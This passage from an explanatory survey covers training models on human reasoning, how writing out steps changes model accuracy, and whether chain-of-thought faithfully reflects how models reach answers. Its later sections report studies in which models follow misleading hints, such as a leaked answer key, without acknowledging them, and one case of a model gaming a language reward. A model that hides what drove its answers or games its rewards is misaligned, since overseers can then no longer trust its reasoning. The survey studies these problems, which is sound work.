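The researchers revised the human solutions three times. They added headings such as "But wait..." to mark obstacles, then a section for trying special cases. They also noticed that people usually write up a solution after finding it, so they often state a conclusion before the steps that support it, as in "we need to make 6". None of the revisions helped, and accuracy stayed between 3.9% and 5.0%. When a language model edited the last version, accuracy rose to 7.8% with one set of instructions and 10.0% with another, which fits the paraphrase result in *Shape of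 Thought*.

Closeness probably explains part of the gap, since QwQ also belongs to the Qwen family, but it can't easily explain all of it. Du and colleagues also trained the model on thousands of solutions from another Qwen model that doesn't produce long reasoning, and accuracy reached only about 12%. QwQ's traces contained something useful that those solutions lacked.

The experts' solutions were not think-aloud transcripts either. The experts documented their thoughts in great detail for a reader, which is Level 3 in Ericsson and Simon's scheme and may have changed how they worked. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* reports that models do better with reasoning that annotators have spelled out than with traces left as a by-product, so explicitness isn't necessarily the problem. Du and colleagues used only 50 problems and one student model, and they remain optimistic that better human data could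 work.

### Do models learn the steps or the shape?

The experts' solutions may have lacked the right overall structure. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much structure matters by damaging 4,618 correct QwQ traces in different ways and training a separate copy of a model on each damaged set. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

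| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| Steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Steps deleted, leaving only the final solution | 49.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. The claim about structure is well supported, since shuffling the steps eliminated the whole benefit of training, but the claim about content is too strong. Training on undamaged traces improved accuracy by 9.6 points. Using traces with wrong answers reduced that gain by a third, and corrupting 70% of the digits reduced it by nearly half.

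The last row is the most relevant to human data. After the researchers deleted the exploration, the remaining text was a finished solution with an explanation, much like one in a textbook. Training on this text made the model worse. If this also holds for human-written reasoning, an editor who cuts dead ends from a transcript may be removing the part the model would have learned the most from.

More exploration isn't always better, though. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that models trained on traces that keep branching off without following any idea very far get stuck in the same way. Removing the most frequently branching traces improved results. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* describes cutting a block from the middle of each trace, about a fifth of the text overall. Average accuracy rose slightly for every model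 tested, in one case from 65.8% to 67.5%. Keeping only the beginning or only the end usually lowered accuracy.

These results can be consistent with the harm from deleting steps because the cuts were different. Removing one block leaves long stretches in which each step still follows from the last, while deleting steps throughout a trace breaks many of those links. A raw transcript of someone thinking aloud may also have gaps throughout, because people tend to go quiet at the hardest moments.

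### How do people's spoken thoughts differ from a model's?

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,346 human think-aloud transcripts with 450 traces from 15 models on the same 30 problems. The problems ranged from ones with a clear answer to open-ended cases, such as what to do about a friend who takes a day or two to answer messages. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 labelled each trace for 28 features of reasoning, such as checking a step or working backwards from a goal.

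Every feature in the human transcripts also appeared in the models' traces. After adjustment for length, 25 of the 28 features were more common in the models' traces. People commented more often than the models on their circumstances and on their own knowledge or ability, such as saying they weren't good at this type of problem. The researchers point out that some of the difference may come from what people leave unsaid. GPT-4.1 may also detect features more easily in a model's orderly prose than in transcribed speech.

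Human transcripts and model traces differed most clearly when the answer was wrong. On a scale from 0 to 2, people's transcripts averaged 1.81 for logical coherence when they reached a right answer and 1.02 when they didn't, while the gap for models was only 0.18. A reader could therefore often tell from a person's transcript that something had gone wrong, while a model's trace would still read well. Models did check their steps much less often in traces that ended in a wrong answer than in those that ended in a right one (0.21 against 0.79), which would give a careful reader some warning.

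Judging by the averages, only about 38% of the human answers were right, compared with about 80% of the models'. A developer who filtered the human transcripts for correct answers would discard most of them.

Models also write more smoothly than people when asked to imitate them. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) used 630 remarks that ten students made while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. They asked GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the student's next remark. After one student said only "Two atoms", the model wrote a nearly complete solution.

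The average similarity between the model's remarks and the students' was 0.16, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. It rose to 0.19 when the model also had the problem and the student's earlier work. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two students' remarks would be to each other. Comparing each remark with the text just before it is more informative. The students jumped between ideas more than the model did. The model's remarks were closer than theirs to the preceding text by 0.22, and by 0.44 when it had the extra information.

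GPT-4.1 also greatly overestimated how well the students would do. The students got about 36% of the steps right, but the model's average estimate was 69%, or 83% with the extra information. Borchers and colleagues suspect that models learn mostly from expert solutions, which leave out confusion and frustration. They used simple prompts and didn't fine-tune the model, so training on real transcripts might reduce these differences. Halting human transcripts could be better training data than fluent traces that solve the problem for a tutor that has to anticipate students' mistakes.

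### What a transcript adds to a choice

Human transcripts also help researchers study how people decide. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) studied 72 people who thought aloud while making 19 choices between gambles. They asked a language model to write small programs that might describe how each person chose, giving it only the person's choices in one condition and both the choices and the transcripts in the other.

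The researchers tested the programs on ten choices that the language model hadn't seen. They scored each program with

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where k is the number of adjustable quantities in the program, n is the number of choices and L is the probability it gives to the choices the person made. A lower score is better, and the first term penalises complicated programs. The transcripts led to a better score for 43 of the 72 people, and the average improvement was statistically reliable (p = 0.001).

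For 50 people, the best program found with transcripts was also of a different type from the best one found without them. Many programs changed from comparing the two gambles directly to first combining each gamble's prizes and probabilities into a single value. Some of these changes could be due to chance, because two searches using only the choices might also have produced different types. The better predictions are stronger evidence that the transcripts contained information missing from the choices.

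As with the chatbot users' notes, better predictions don't prove that the transcripts were accurate. Everyone in the study also thought aloud. Thinking aloud changed people's choices between gambles in Russo and colleagues' experiment, so the programs may not describe how people choose in silence.

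## Does writing out steps change a model's answers?

Language models, like people, choose between gambles differently when they put their reasoning into words. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe an experiment in which models that wrote out steps almost always picked the gamble with the highest average payoff. Without the steps, they chose erratically and sometimes ignored the probabilities completely.

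A change in a model's answers caused by writing out steps is the machine counterpart of reactivity, and it is easier to study than the human kind. Someone who has solved a problem aloud can't solve it afresh in silence, so psychologists usually have to compare different people. A model keeps no memory of its first attempt, so a researcher can give it the same question with and without written steps. The silent condition is also stricter for models, because a model that answers at once has written nothing before its answer, while people working in silence may still talk to themselves in their heads.

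### Why would steps matter?

A language model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed stack of layers. It then adds the new token to the input and starts again at the bottom of the stack. If there are L layers and the model writes n tokens before its answer, the answer can depend on a chain of up to

L(n + 1)

stages of computation, compared with L if it answers at once. In long multiplication, for example, a model can spend a few passes on each partial product and then add them.

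Later passes can access some of what the layers computed for earlier tokens, but only the token itself returns to the first layer. Any chain of computation longer than L stages therefore has to pass through the written text. This works well for multiplication, because partial products are easy to write down, but much less well for faces, which are hard to describe in words.

The written steps also influence the answer that follows. A model that has written "the red machines come from this factory" will probably assign the next red machine to that factory too, because in the text it learned from, answers usually agree with the reasoning before them. If the useful information is hard to put into words, the steps may contain little of it and still have a large effect on the answer.

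Extra passes through the model don't seem to help much by themselves. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) gave six models short worked solutions padded with fluent text that contained no reasoning. The models did about as well as with the unpadded solutions. With real reasoning of similar length, they did 2 to 25 percentage points better than with padding. Wang and Reid also cite earlier work in which models learned to use meaningless filler tokens on some algorithmic tasks, but only with special training.

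### Tasks that are harder for people who think in words

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for tasks where writing out steps makes models do worse. They took six tasks from psychology in which thinking in words can hurt people's performance, and had models answer either directly or after writing out their reasoning. The table covers the three models that did all six tasks.

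| Task | GPT-4o, direct and with steps | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar | 87.5%, 64.4% | 65.9%, 67.7% | 70.7%, 62.7% |
| Matching faces | 64.0%, 51.2% | 97.8%, 94.8% | 44.0%, 29.6% |
| Categories with exceptions (rounds needed to learn them) | 2.9, 12.5 | 2.3, 6.4 | 2.4, 5.5 |
| Spotting a contradiction (largest set of sentences) | 53.2%, 93.9% | 65.2%, 67.5% | 62.7%, 58.8% |
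| Tilting cups | 38%, 40% | 42%, 38% | 42%, 38% |
| Choosing an apartment (medium difficulty) | 57%, 56% | 62%, 72% | 57%, 58% |

In the grammar task, a hidden set of rules generated strings of letters. A model saw 15 valid strings and had to say whether another string followed the same rules. Invalid strings had a single letter changed. People can learn to tell valid strings from invalid ones without being able to explain how. Liu and colleagues could test eight models both with and without written steps. Seven did worse with steps, though three of those lost only about two points.

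The paper's most striking result is a 36-point fall in accuracy, from 94.0% for GPT-4o answering directly to 57.7% for OpenAI's o1-preview. Liu and colleagues compared two different models because o1-preview always reasons before answering. The 23-point fall when GPT-4o wrote out steps is better evidence, since it compares a model with itself. The 440 problems they gave o1-preview also seem to have been unusually easy, since GPT-4o got 94.0% of them right without steps but only 87.5% of the full set.

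A likely explanation is that models write down a wrong rule and then follow it. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) reports that models were poor at stating the pattern behind a set of examples, and that most of their correct answers came from inference that did not appear in the written steps.

In the face task, a model saw a photograph and had to find the same person among five others. All the faces matched on race, gender, age group, eye colour and hair, so an ordinary description didn't help. All six models did worse when they wrote out steps. Two scored below chance either way, so their results mean little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell by only three points, but its error rate more than doubled, from 2.2% to 5.2%.

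The third task came from Williams and colleagues' work on explanation. A model had to learn the labels of ten vehicles over up to 15 rounds, and it was given the right label after each guess. One feature predicted the label for eight of the vehicles, and each vehicle also had its own licence plate. All the earlier feedback stayed in the model's input, so it only had to look up the plate. When GPT-4o answered directly, it usually did this by the second or third round. When it wrote out steps, it still got only about eight of the ten right after 15 rounds, as if it had settled on the rule and ignored the exceptions.

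Strong instructions to match licence plates removed the harm. In this task, then, writing out steps led the models to a poor method, but they could still find the right answer when instructed to use a better one.

### Where the parallel with people fails

In the contradiction task, a model had to say whether two statements could both be true. The first was a statement such as "if A, then always B", and the second was either "A, but not B" or just "not B". People become worse at noticing a contradiction if they first explain how both statements could be true. But writing out steps improved GPT-4o's accuracy from near chance to 94%. Liu and colleagues suggest this difference arose because the people in the original study had no training in logic, while the models had learned from a lot of text about it. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, however, did worse with steps on some sets of sentences.

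In the cup task, the goal is to work out how much water an empty cup needs so that it will spill at the same angle as another cup. People do better if they imagine tilting the cups than if they reason in words. Models have never tilted a cup, so they had no such skill to lose. Writing out steps made no reliable difference to their answers, but with only 100 problems, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of five points.

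In the original apartment study, people saw 48 statements about four apartments for four seconds each, and those who then deliberated chose worse than those who did something else. The models had 320 statements, but could refer back to all of them while adding up the good and bad points. Steps helped in most cases. (Llama 3.1 did far worse, mainly because it often failed to give an answer at all.)

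These explanations are sensible, but each covers only one task. Liu and colleagues accept that their changes to the tasks could also explain why the models differed from people.

They also checked whether writing out steps is more likely to harm models on tasks that people find hard when they think in words than on tasks in general. They took 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without steps and repeatedly drew 50 at random, to match the 50 results in their own study. None of the 100,000 draws had a larger average fall in accuracy than their own results. This is less conclusive than it sounds, because the 50 results came from only six tasks and so aren't independent. Psychology still seems a useful guide to where steps might do harm, as long as someone then tests the model.

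### Is it verbal overshadowing?

The face results look like verbal overshadowing and may partly share its explanation. A description such as "a young woman with short brown hair" leaves out what distinguishes one face from another, so a person or model that relies on it to choose a face will do worse.

The causes can't be entirely the same, though. The witnesses in the robbery experiments described a face they could no longer see, so their words might have interfered with their memory of it. A model has no visual memory of that kind. When the model chose, the first photograph was still in its input, unchanged by the description. A closer human equivalent would be describing a photograph on the table next to the five candidates.

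The description must therefore do harm as an extra input. The model chooses based on both the pictures and the text, and it may give the text too much weight. One could test this by swapping in a description of someone else and seeing whether the choice changes.

People who describe one face can also become worse at recognising other faces, though the harm may wear off if they do another task before trying to recognise them. A model could show a similar carry-over within one conversation, since its earlier descriptions remain in the input. Deleting those descriptions would remove the effect without an intervening task.

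The result with exceptions more closely matches what happens in people. In both cases, the information needed for a correct answer is available and easy to say, but explaining encourages a search for a simple rule.

### Do newer models still do worse?

Developers have since replaced most of the models that Liu and colleagues tested. Many newer models have a thinking mode that users can turn on or off, which makes it easier to compare a model's answers with and without written steps. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) used this setting to test models on simple questions about letters, such as whether a string is a palindrome. These questions are awkward for a language model because a single token often contains several letters.

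The effect of thinking on Qwen3.6-27B depended on how many solved examples were in the prompt.

| Solved examples | Palindrome accuracy without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| 1 | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 88.6% |

With four examples, thinking lowered the share of real palindromes that the model recognised from 91% to 77%, while it rejected nearly all the other strings either way. Verbal overshadowing is a poor explanation for this drop, because checking a palindrome letter by letter is easy to describe. The model may instead have sometimes miscopied a letter as it wrote the string out, which would fit the results because one wrong letter makes a palindrome look like an ordinary string but seldom makes an ordinary string look like a palindrome. This is only a guess, and it doesn't explain why thinking helped when there were no examples.

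Another model, Gemma4-31B, did about equally well in both modes on the easier tasks. Larni and colleagues also say that thinking helped DeepSeek-R1-32B, but turning off that model's thinking mode didn't stop it from reasoning, so the comparison shows little. They tested only open models of up to 32 billion parameters, and they note that the two modes can differ in ways other than the written steps, such as prompt format.

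Thinking has mixed effects on everyday reasoning too. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended thinking helped with questions where a literal reading misses what someone means, but hurt on some physics questions and trick wordings that models could get right without it. On questions about what other people believe or want, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models failed more often when their reasoning was longer. They often started from one of the answer options and tried to justify it. They did better when made to reason first and compare the options afterwards.

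Sometimes people want a model to move away from its quick answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) extends Liu and colleagues' idea to tests of implicit bias, which may measure associations that models pick up from the statistics of text. Relying less on these associations would be a disadvantage in the grammar task but an improvement in the bias tests.

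### Can a model think for too long?

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, says researchers often find that accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a study in which wrong answers used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched between ideas far more often. It also cites evidence that the best length is shorter for more capable models.

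But models also write more when a problem is hard, so long reasoning may be a sign of difficulty rather than a cause of failure. Wang and Reid tried to separate the two by having 25 models attempt the same questions many times. They then paired attempts that followed the same plan, one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. On competition mathematics, the longer attempts by 13 independently trained reasoning models were right only half a percentage point less often than the shorter ones. Several models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained about two points from the extra length.

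When longer attempts did better, the extra text tended to contain checks, such as substituting an answer into the original equation. Restating or elaborating on a step made no difference.

This is good evidence that wordiness alone does little harm in mathematics, though Wang and Reid also found that wordier steps hurt two of four model families on commonsense questions. It can't rule out harm from thinking too long, because a model might do worse by abandoning a good plan for a bad one, and Wang and Reid deliberately excluded such cases. Limiting thinking tokens improved results on the questions about beliefs, which is stronger evidence of harm than a correlation with length.

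### What does a readable form cost?

Letting a model write whatever steps lead to right answers can make those steps hard to read, as happened when R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese. To prevent this in R1, *DeepSeek-R1* describes an extra reward during reinforcement learning:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

DeepSeek added this language reward directly to the other rewards. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and the target language is English. A trace with a fifth of its words in Chinese gets a language reward of 0.8, while one entirely in English gets 1. Training would then favour English even if mixing the languages made a right answer 15 percentage points more likely, because the mixed trace would gain 0.15 on average for accuracy and lose 0.2 for language.

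To measure how the language reward affects performance, DeepSeek trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, both with and without it. The model mixed languages more and more as training went on without the reward, but kept to one language when the reward was included. The reward left its mathematics performance about the same and made it slightly worse at coding. DeepSeek considered the more readable text worth this slight loss. The test covers only one small model, but it suggests that keeping to a single familiar language reduces performance very little.

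Reasoning in a less familiar language lowers a model's accuracy much more. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested six models on mathematics and science questions in 11 languages. When they asked a model to think in a given language, it often used English or Chinese instead. To force it to use the requested language, they started its reasoning with a sentence in that language saying that it would think in it.

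| Model and test | Reasoning in the requested language, asked and forced | Right answers, asked and forced |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 14B, AIME | 40.9%, 95.9% | 27.2%, 14.4% |
| R1-Distill 32B, AIME | 46.3%, 97.9% | 25.5%, 17.0% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, AIME | 32.9%, 95.8% | 44.8%, 29.6% |
| R1-Distill 32B, graduate-level science | 42.3%, 96.6% | 40.3%, 33.4% |
| R1-Distill 32B, school mathematics | 94.0%, 98.8% | 70.2%, 71.7% |

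Both 32-billion-parameter models got about a third fewer AIME problems right. The R1 model did no worse on school mathematics, probably because those problems need less reasoning.

The loss seems to come from the models' lack of practice reasoning in most languages, not from making the steps readable. The models did consistently better when they reasoned in English, even if the question was in another language, and English steps are readable to anyone who knows English. But a Thai speaker who wants to check the steps in Thai gets a less accurate model.

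Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 translated traces in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The model then used the language it was trained on nearly every time for Thai and Telugu and about 80% of the time for Japanese, but its accuracy fell. Increasing the number of traces to 250 recovered little of the loss. Even 250 traces is very little training, and software had translated both the questions and the traces, so better data might help more.

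Rewarding a model for using a particular language can also go wrong. *Think Natively* (2025) trained a model called M-Thinker with such a reward and found that removing the reward raised accuracy but left the model answering every question in English. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that M-Thinker sometimes satisfied the reward by including just enough of the target language to pass an automatic check, while much of its reasoning was still in English or Chinese. DeepSeek's reward is harder to exploit this way because every foreign word lowers it, but nonsense in the right language would still earn the full reward.

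Steps don't have to be in a human language. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes training a model to reason in short sequences of invented tokens, which people can't check by reading. Shuffling the tokens made its answers worse, so their order mattered, as it does with ordinary words. Cutting the reasoning off after 32 tokens did less damage than cutting off reasoning in words at the same point, because the model had learned to keep its steps short.

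## Do a model's written steps show how it reached its answer?

Writing out steps can change a model's answer without showing how the model reached it. The steps may be clear and still leave out what the answer was based on.

Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that 5² + 12² = 169, so the third side is 13 cm, and that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. These steps are legible, because anyone who remembers Pythagoras's theorem can follow them. They are also plausible, meaning they look like a good reason for the answer. But they may not be faithful to the computation that produced the answer, because the model's internal activity may already have indicated 30 before it wrote anything.

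*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counts a model's written steps as faithful only if they are sound reasoning, influence the answer, and disclose everything relevant that influenced it. The soundness requirement seems out of place, since a model that guessed and wrote "I guessed" would fail it despite accurately describing how it reached its answer.

No single test can fully show whether a model's written steps match how it reached its answer, because nobody has a full record of a large model's computation to compare with the steps. Researchers instead change the question, the steps or the model's internal activity and see what happens to the answer. Some of these tests show whether the steps influence the answer, and others show whether the steps leave out something that influenced it, so a model can pass one kind and fail the other.

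### Adding a hint

A researcher can ask the triangle question with four options and see the model choose 30, then ask it again with an extra line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is 32. If the model now chooses 32, the hint presumably caused the change. The researcher then checks whether the steps mention the professor. Over many questions, this gives

acknowledgement rate = (changed answers whose steps credit the hint) / (all answers that changed to match the hint)

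In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave a subtler hint by reordering the options in the worked examples so that the right answer always had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often then chose that letter, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the pattern in their steps and gave other reasons for the wrong answer.

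In 2025 Anthropic ran hint tests on two models trained to reason at length. It compared giving a model a hint to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam. An honest student who used the note would say so when explaining the answer. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 open models and 498 questions. The hints in the prompts always pointed to a wrong answer, and 10,276 answers changed to match them. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the steps openly relied on the hint.

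| Hint | Answers that changed to match it | Steps that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question contain it as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

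The overall rate was 69.7%, with individual models ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used was a poor predictor of its rate.

Some of these answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint. The hint about an earlier conversation changed only about 11% of answers. If even 2% or 3% of all answers would have moved to the same option without the hint, they would make up a substantial share of its 650 cases. In those cases, the hint would have had no influence for the written steps to mention, which could explain part of its low score.

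### Three scores for DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 39% of the time in Anthropic's study and 74.8% of the time in Young's. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit. For example, the hint about the stolen answer key included an instruction to use the information. Young also suggests that DeepSeek-R1 may have changed between the studies, and that the two studies judged acknowledgement differently.

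The scoring method alone can make a large difference to the measured rate. Young also scored the same traces with a procedure that first searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. With that procedure, DeepSeek-R1's rate was 94.8%.

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young compared three such methods on identical data and got overall faithfulness rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The method also affected how models ranked, with Qwen3.5-27B first by the phrase-and-panel method but seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 judged the steps. These two methods differed most on the cases involving the professor. In 883 of those cases, only the phrase-and-panel method counted the steps as faithful, and in two, only Claude Sonnet 4 did.

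A trace might say, "The professor says 32. Let me check," and then give a bad calculation that ends in 32. A phrase search would count this as an acknowledgement, but a judge who asks whether the reasoning depended on the professor might not, and both methods are reasonable. A rate such as 39% or 75% therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, and it doesn't measure the share of the model's reasoning that is honest.

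### What the final answer leaves out

Many models produce a long trace and then a separate, shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the hinted wrong answer, and searched the trace and the final answer for words connected with the hint. The words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the final answer in 0.5%. In an extreme case, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used the words in 93% of its traces but in none of its 819 final answers.

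Young's *Lie to Me* interprets a similar gap as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement. The evidence for that is weak. The prompt told models to select exactly one answer and didn't ask for an explanation, so a short reply that didn't mention the professor was a normal way to follow the instructions. The word lists also included common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which could easily appear by chance in a trace of several thousand words.

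The gap still matters to anyone who sees only the final answer. A justification in that answer resembles a retrospective report, and a low rate of acknowledgement in final answers is weak evidence about the trace that came before.

### Changing the steps

Researchers use hint tests to look for causes that the written steps leave out. To find out whether the steps themselves influence the answer, they can tamper with them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) added mistakes to models' steps, reworded the steps or cut them short, and checked whether the answer changed. According to Young's review of the research, the effect varied a great deal between tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* describes the 2023 paper's finding that a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its steps more than models with 810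 million or 175 billion.

In the triangle example, a researcher could change the third side from 13 to 16, delete everything after it, and let the model continue. If the model then writes 33, it has used the altered number. If it writes 30, it either detected the mistake or reached the answer another way. Barez and colleagues describe the second result occurring without tampering, when a model works out the third side as 16 and later adds 13 without comment.

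In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) did this with three small models, using only questions the models had already answered correctly. The table shows how often the planted error led to a wrong answer.

| Model | School mathematics | General knowledge | Hard reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

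Before any tampering, Gemma's accuracy on the three tests was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so errors spread to its answers more often on the tests where it was less accurate. The type of error could also have produced this difference, because Jia and Mu had changed numbers in the mathematics problems but inserted false statements in the others. They therefore tried false statements in school mathematics too, and these led to a wrong answer only 6.5% of the time. Changed numbers in a harder arithmetic test led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time.

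They attribute nearly all of the variation they could explain to difficulty and less than 1% to the kind of error. That is hard to accept as a general rule, because the kind of error mattered a great deal in their harder arithmetic test, where false statements led to a wrong answer only 18.6% of the time.

The 40.9% figure for hard puzzles is also probably too high. When two people checked a random sample, they found the planted error had caused the wrong answer in 24% of the puzzles, 15% of the general-knowledge questions and none of the school mathematics. The three kinds of question still rank in the same order, but the differences between them are smaller.

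When the model recovers from the error, the test can't easily show why. Jia and Mu used another AI model to sort recoveries into those where the model ignored the error and those where it explicitly corrected it. The share classed as ignoring it ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the wording of the instructions. The distinction matters because a model that reads a wrong number and fixes it is using its steps well. DeepSeek-R1-Distill's low numbers may partly reflect a habit of checking, which its developers encouraged through training.

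### Stopping the steps early

Another way to test the steps is to interrupt them. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, stopped models after every sentence of a trace and forced them to answer at once. This gives a series of answers

A₀, A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ

where A₀ is the answer without any steps and Aₙ is the answer after all of them. If a model gives 30 at every point in the triangle problem, the steps never changed its answer. If it starts with 17 (by forgetting the third side) and switches to 30 after calculating 13, they probably did.

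Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its last change. These averages vary greatly between tasks. The table leaves out changes that the model soon reversed.

| Task | Answer never changed | Accuracy lost without any steps |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 98.8% | Almost none |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 14.6 points |
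| Mathematics with a numerical answer | 23.5% | 60.3 points |

The paper's title describes how the model chose tools fairly well, but not how it did mathematics. The later steps may have a purpose even when they don't change the answer. Someone who checks a sum and finds no mistake keeps the same answer, but she couldn't have known she would before checking. Datta and colleagues could identify the last change only by looking back over the finished trace.

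### Reading the answer from inside the model

Interrupting a model puts it in an unusual situation. Researchers can avoid this by training a probe, a small program that uses the model's internal activity to predict the final answer while the model is still writing.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared the probe with another AI model that read the steps so far and identified which answer, if any, the trace had reached. On general-knowledge questions, the probe predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the beginning, long before the other model could. On graduate-level science questions, both started near chance and improved gradually.

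The researchers measured how much the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement differed as the trace went on, with zero meaning that they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on general knowledge and 0.012 on science. The contrast between the two subjects was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, with differences of 0.435 on general knowledge and 0.227 on science.

Boppana and colleagues call the early general-knowledge steps "performative", which suggests a show put on for an audience. The experiment can't establish that. A person may have a strong hunch that the answer is B and still go through the other options before committing. The reader in the experiment could also say that the trace hadn't reached an answer yet, so it would naturally lag behind a probe that always had to choose one.

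Some features of the traces seemed to reflect changes inside the model. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in traces where the probe's prediction shifted a lot. The results were inconsistent on whether these shifts happened at the same moment as the backtracking or realisations.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared the timing step by step in nine models. At each step, they checked whether the correct answer had a probability above 0.3 in the model's internal activity and whether it had appeared in the text. Their measure was

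agreement = (steps where both or neither show the answer) / (all steps)

If the model writes six steps about the triangle, and its internal activity favours 30 from the second step but the text reaches 30 only in the sixth, the two agree on the first and last steps, or 33% of the total. The average agreement in the experiment was 61.9%, which is modest given that two unrelated signals, each present half the time, would agree on 50% of steps.

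In 58% of the mismatches, the internal signal had almost stopped changing but the model kept writing. Li and colleagues call these "confabulated steps", but the label refers only to their timing, not to whether they give a false reason. Most of them seem unnecessary. Replacing their text lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, and stopping the model at one of them led to better answers than stopping it at a random step.

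The timing measure is still a crude guide to faithfulness. In the triangle example, the calculation of the third side could accurately describe what the model computed a moment earlier, even with only 33% agreement. The measure also tracks only the correct answer, so a model that has internally settled on a wrong answer counts as undecided.

### When a model can't do without the steps

Several of these results suggest that the steps matter more when the model can't solve the problem without them, which would make sense if models have to use the written text to carry out long computations.

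Written steps don't always matter on hard problems, because some problems are too hard for writing to help. Datta and colleagues found that answers never changed on about 49% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, where accuracy was 5%. Answers never changed on 27% of mathematics competition problems, where accuracy was 73%. The steps may therefore matter most on problems that a model can solve only with them.

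Li and colleagues found apparently conflicting evidence. Agreement in timing tended to be lowest where writing out steps improved accuracy the most (a correlation of −0.42). Much of this came from a single planning test, and the correlation was not statistically reliable when they compared ranks instead of raw values. The results are also compatible, because a model could need its first few steps to find the answer and then write many unnecessary ones.

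The strongest evidence that the steps show how a model reached its answer comes from METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and a Qwen model mathematics problems that were too hard for them to solve without help, along with clues to the answers. The problems were not multiple choice and the answers were whole numbers, so lucky guesses were unlikely. A model that got a problem right had almost certainly used the clue.

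Earlier hint tests used clues that a model could understand at once, such as "the answer is A". METR wrote 131 clues of varying complexity, including one that required the model to solve a puzzle in an email and add 4 to the result. It also measured how well each model could work out each clue without writing anything, so it could identify the clues that the model couldn't use without written steps.

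METR then examined 21,272 attempts that involved such clues. It found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the main steps of working out the clue nor mentioned using one, and those three may have been labeling errors.

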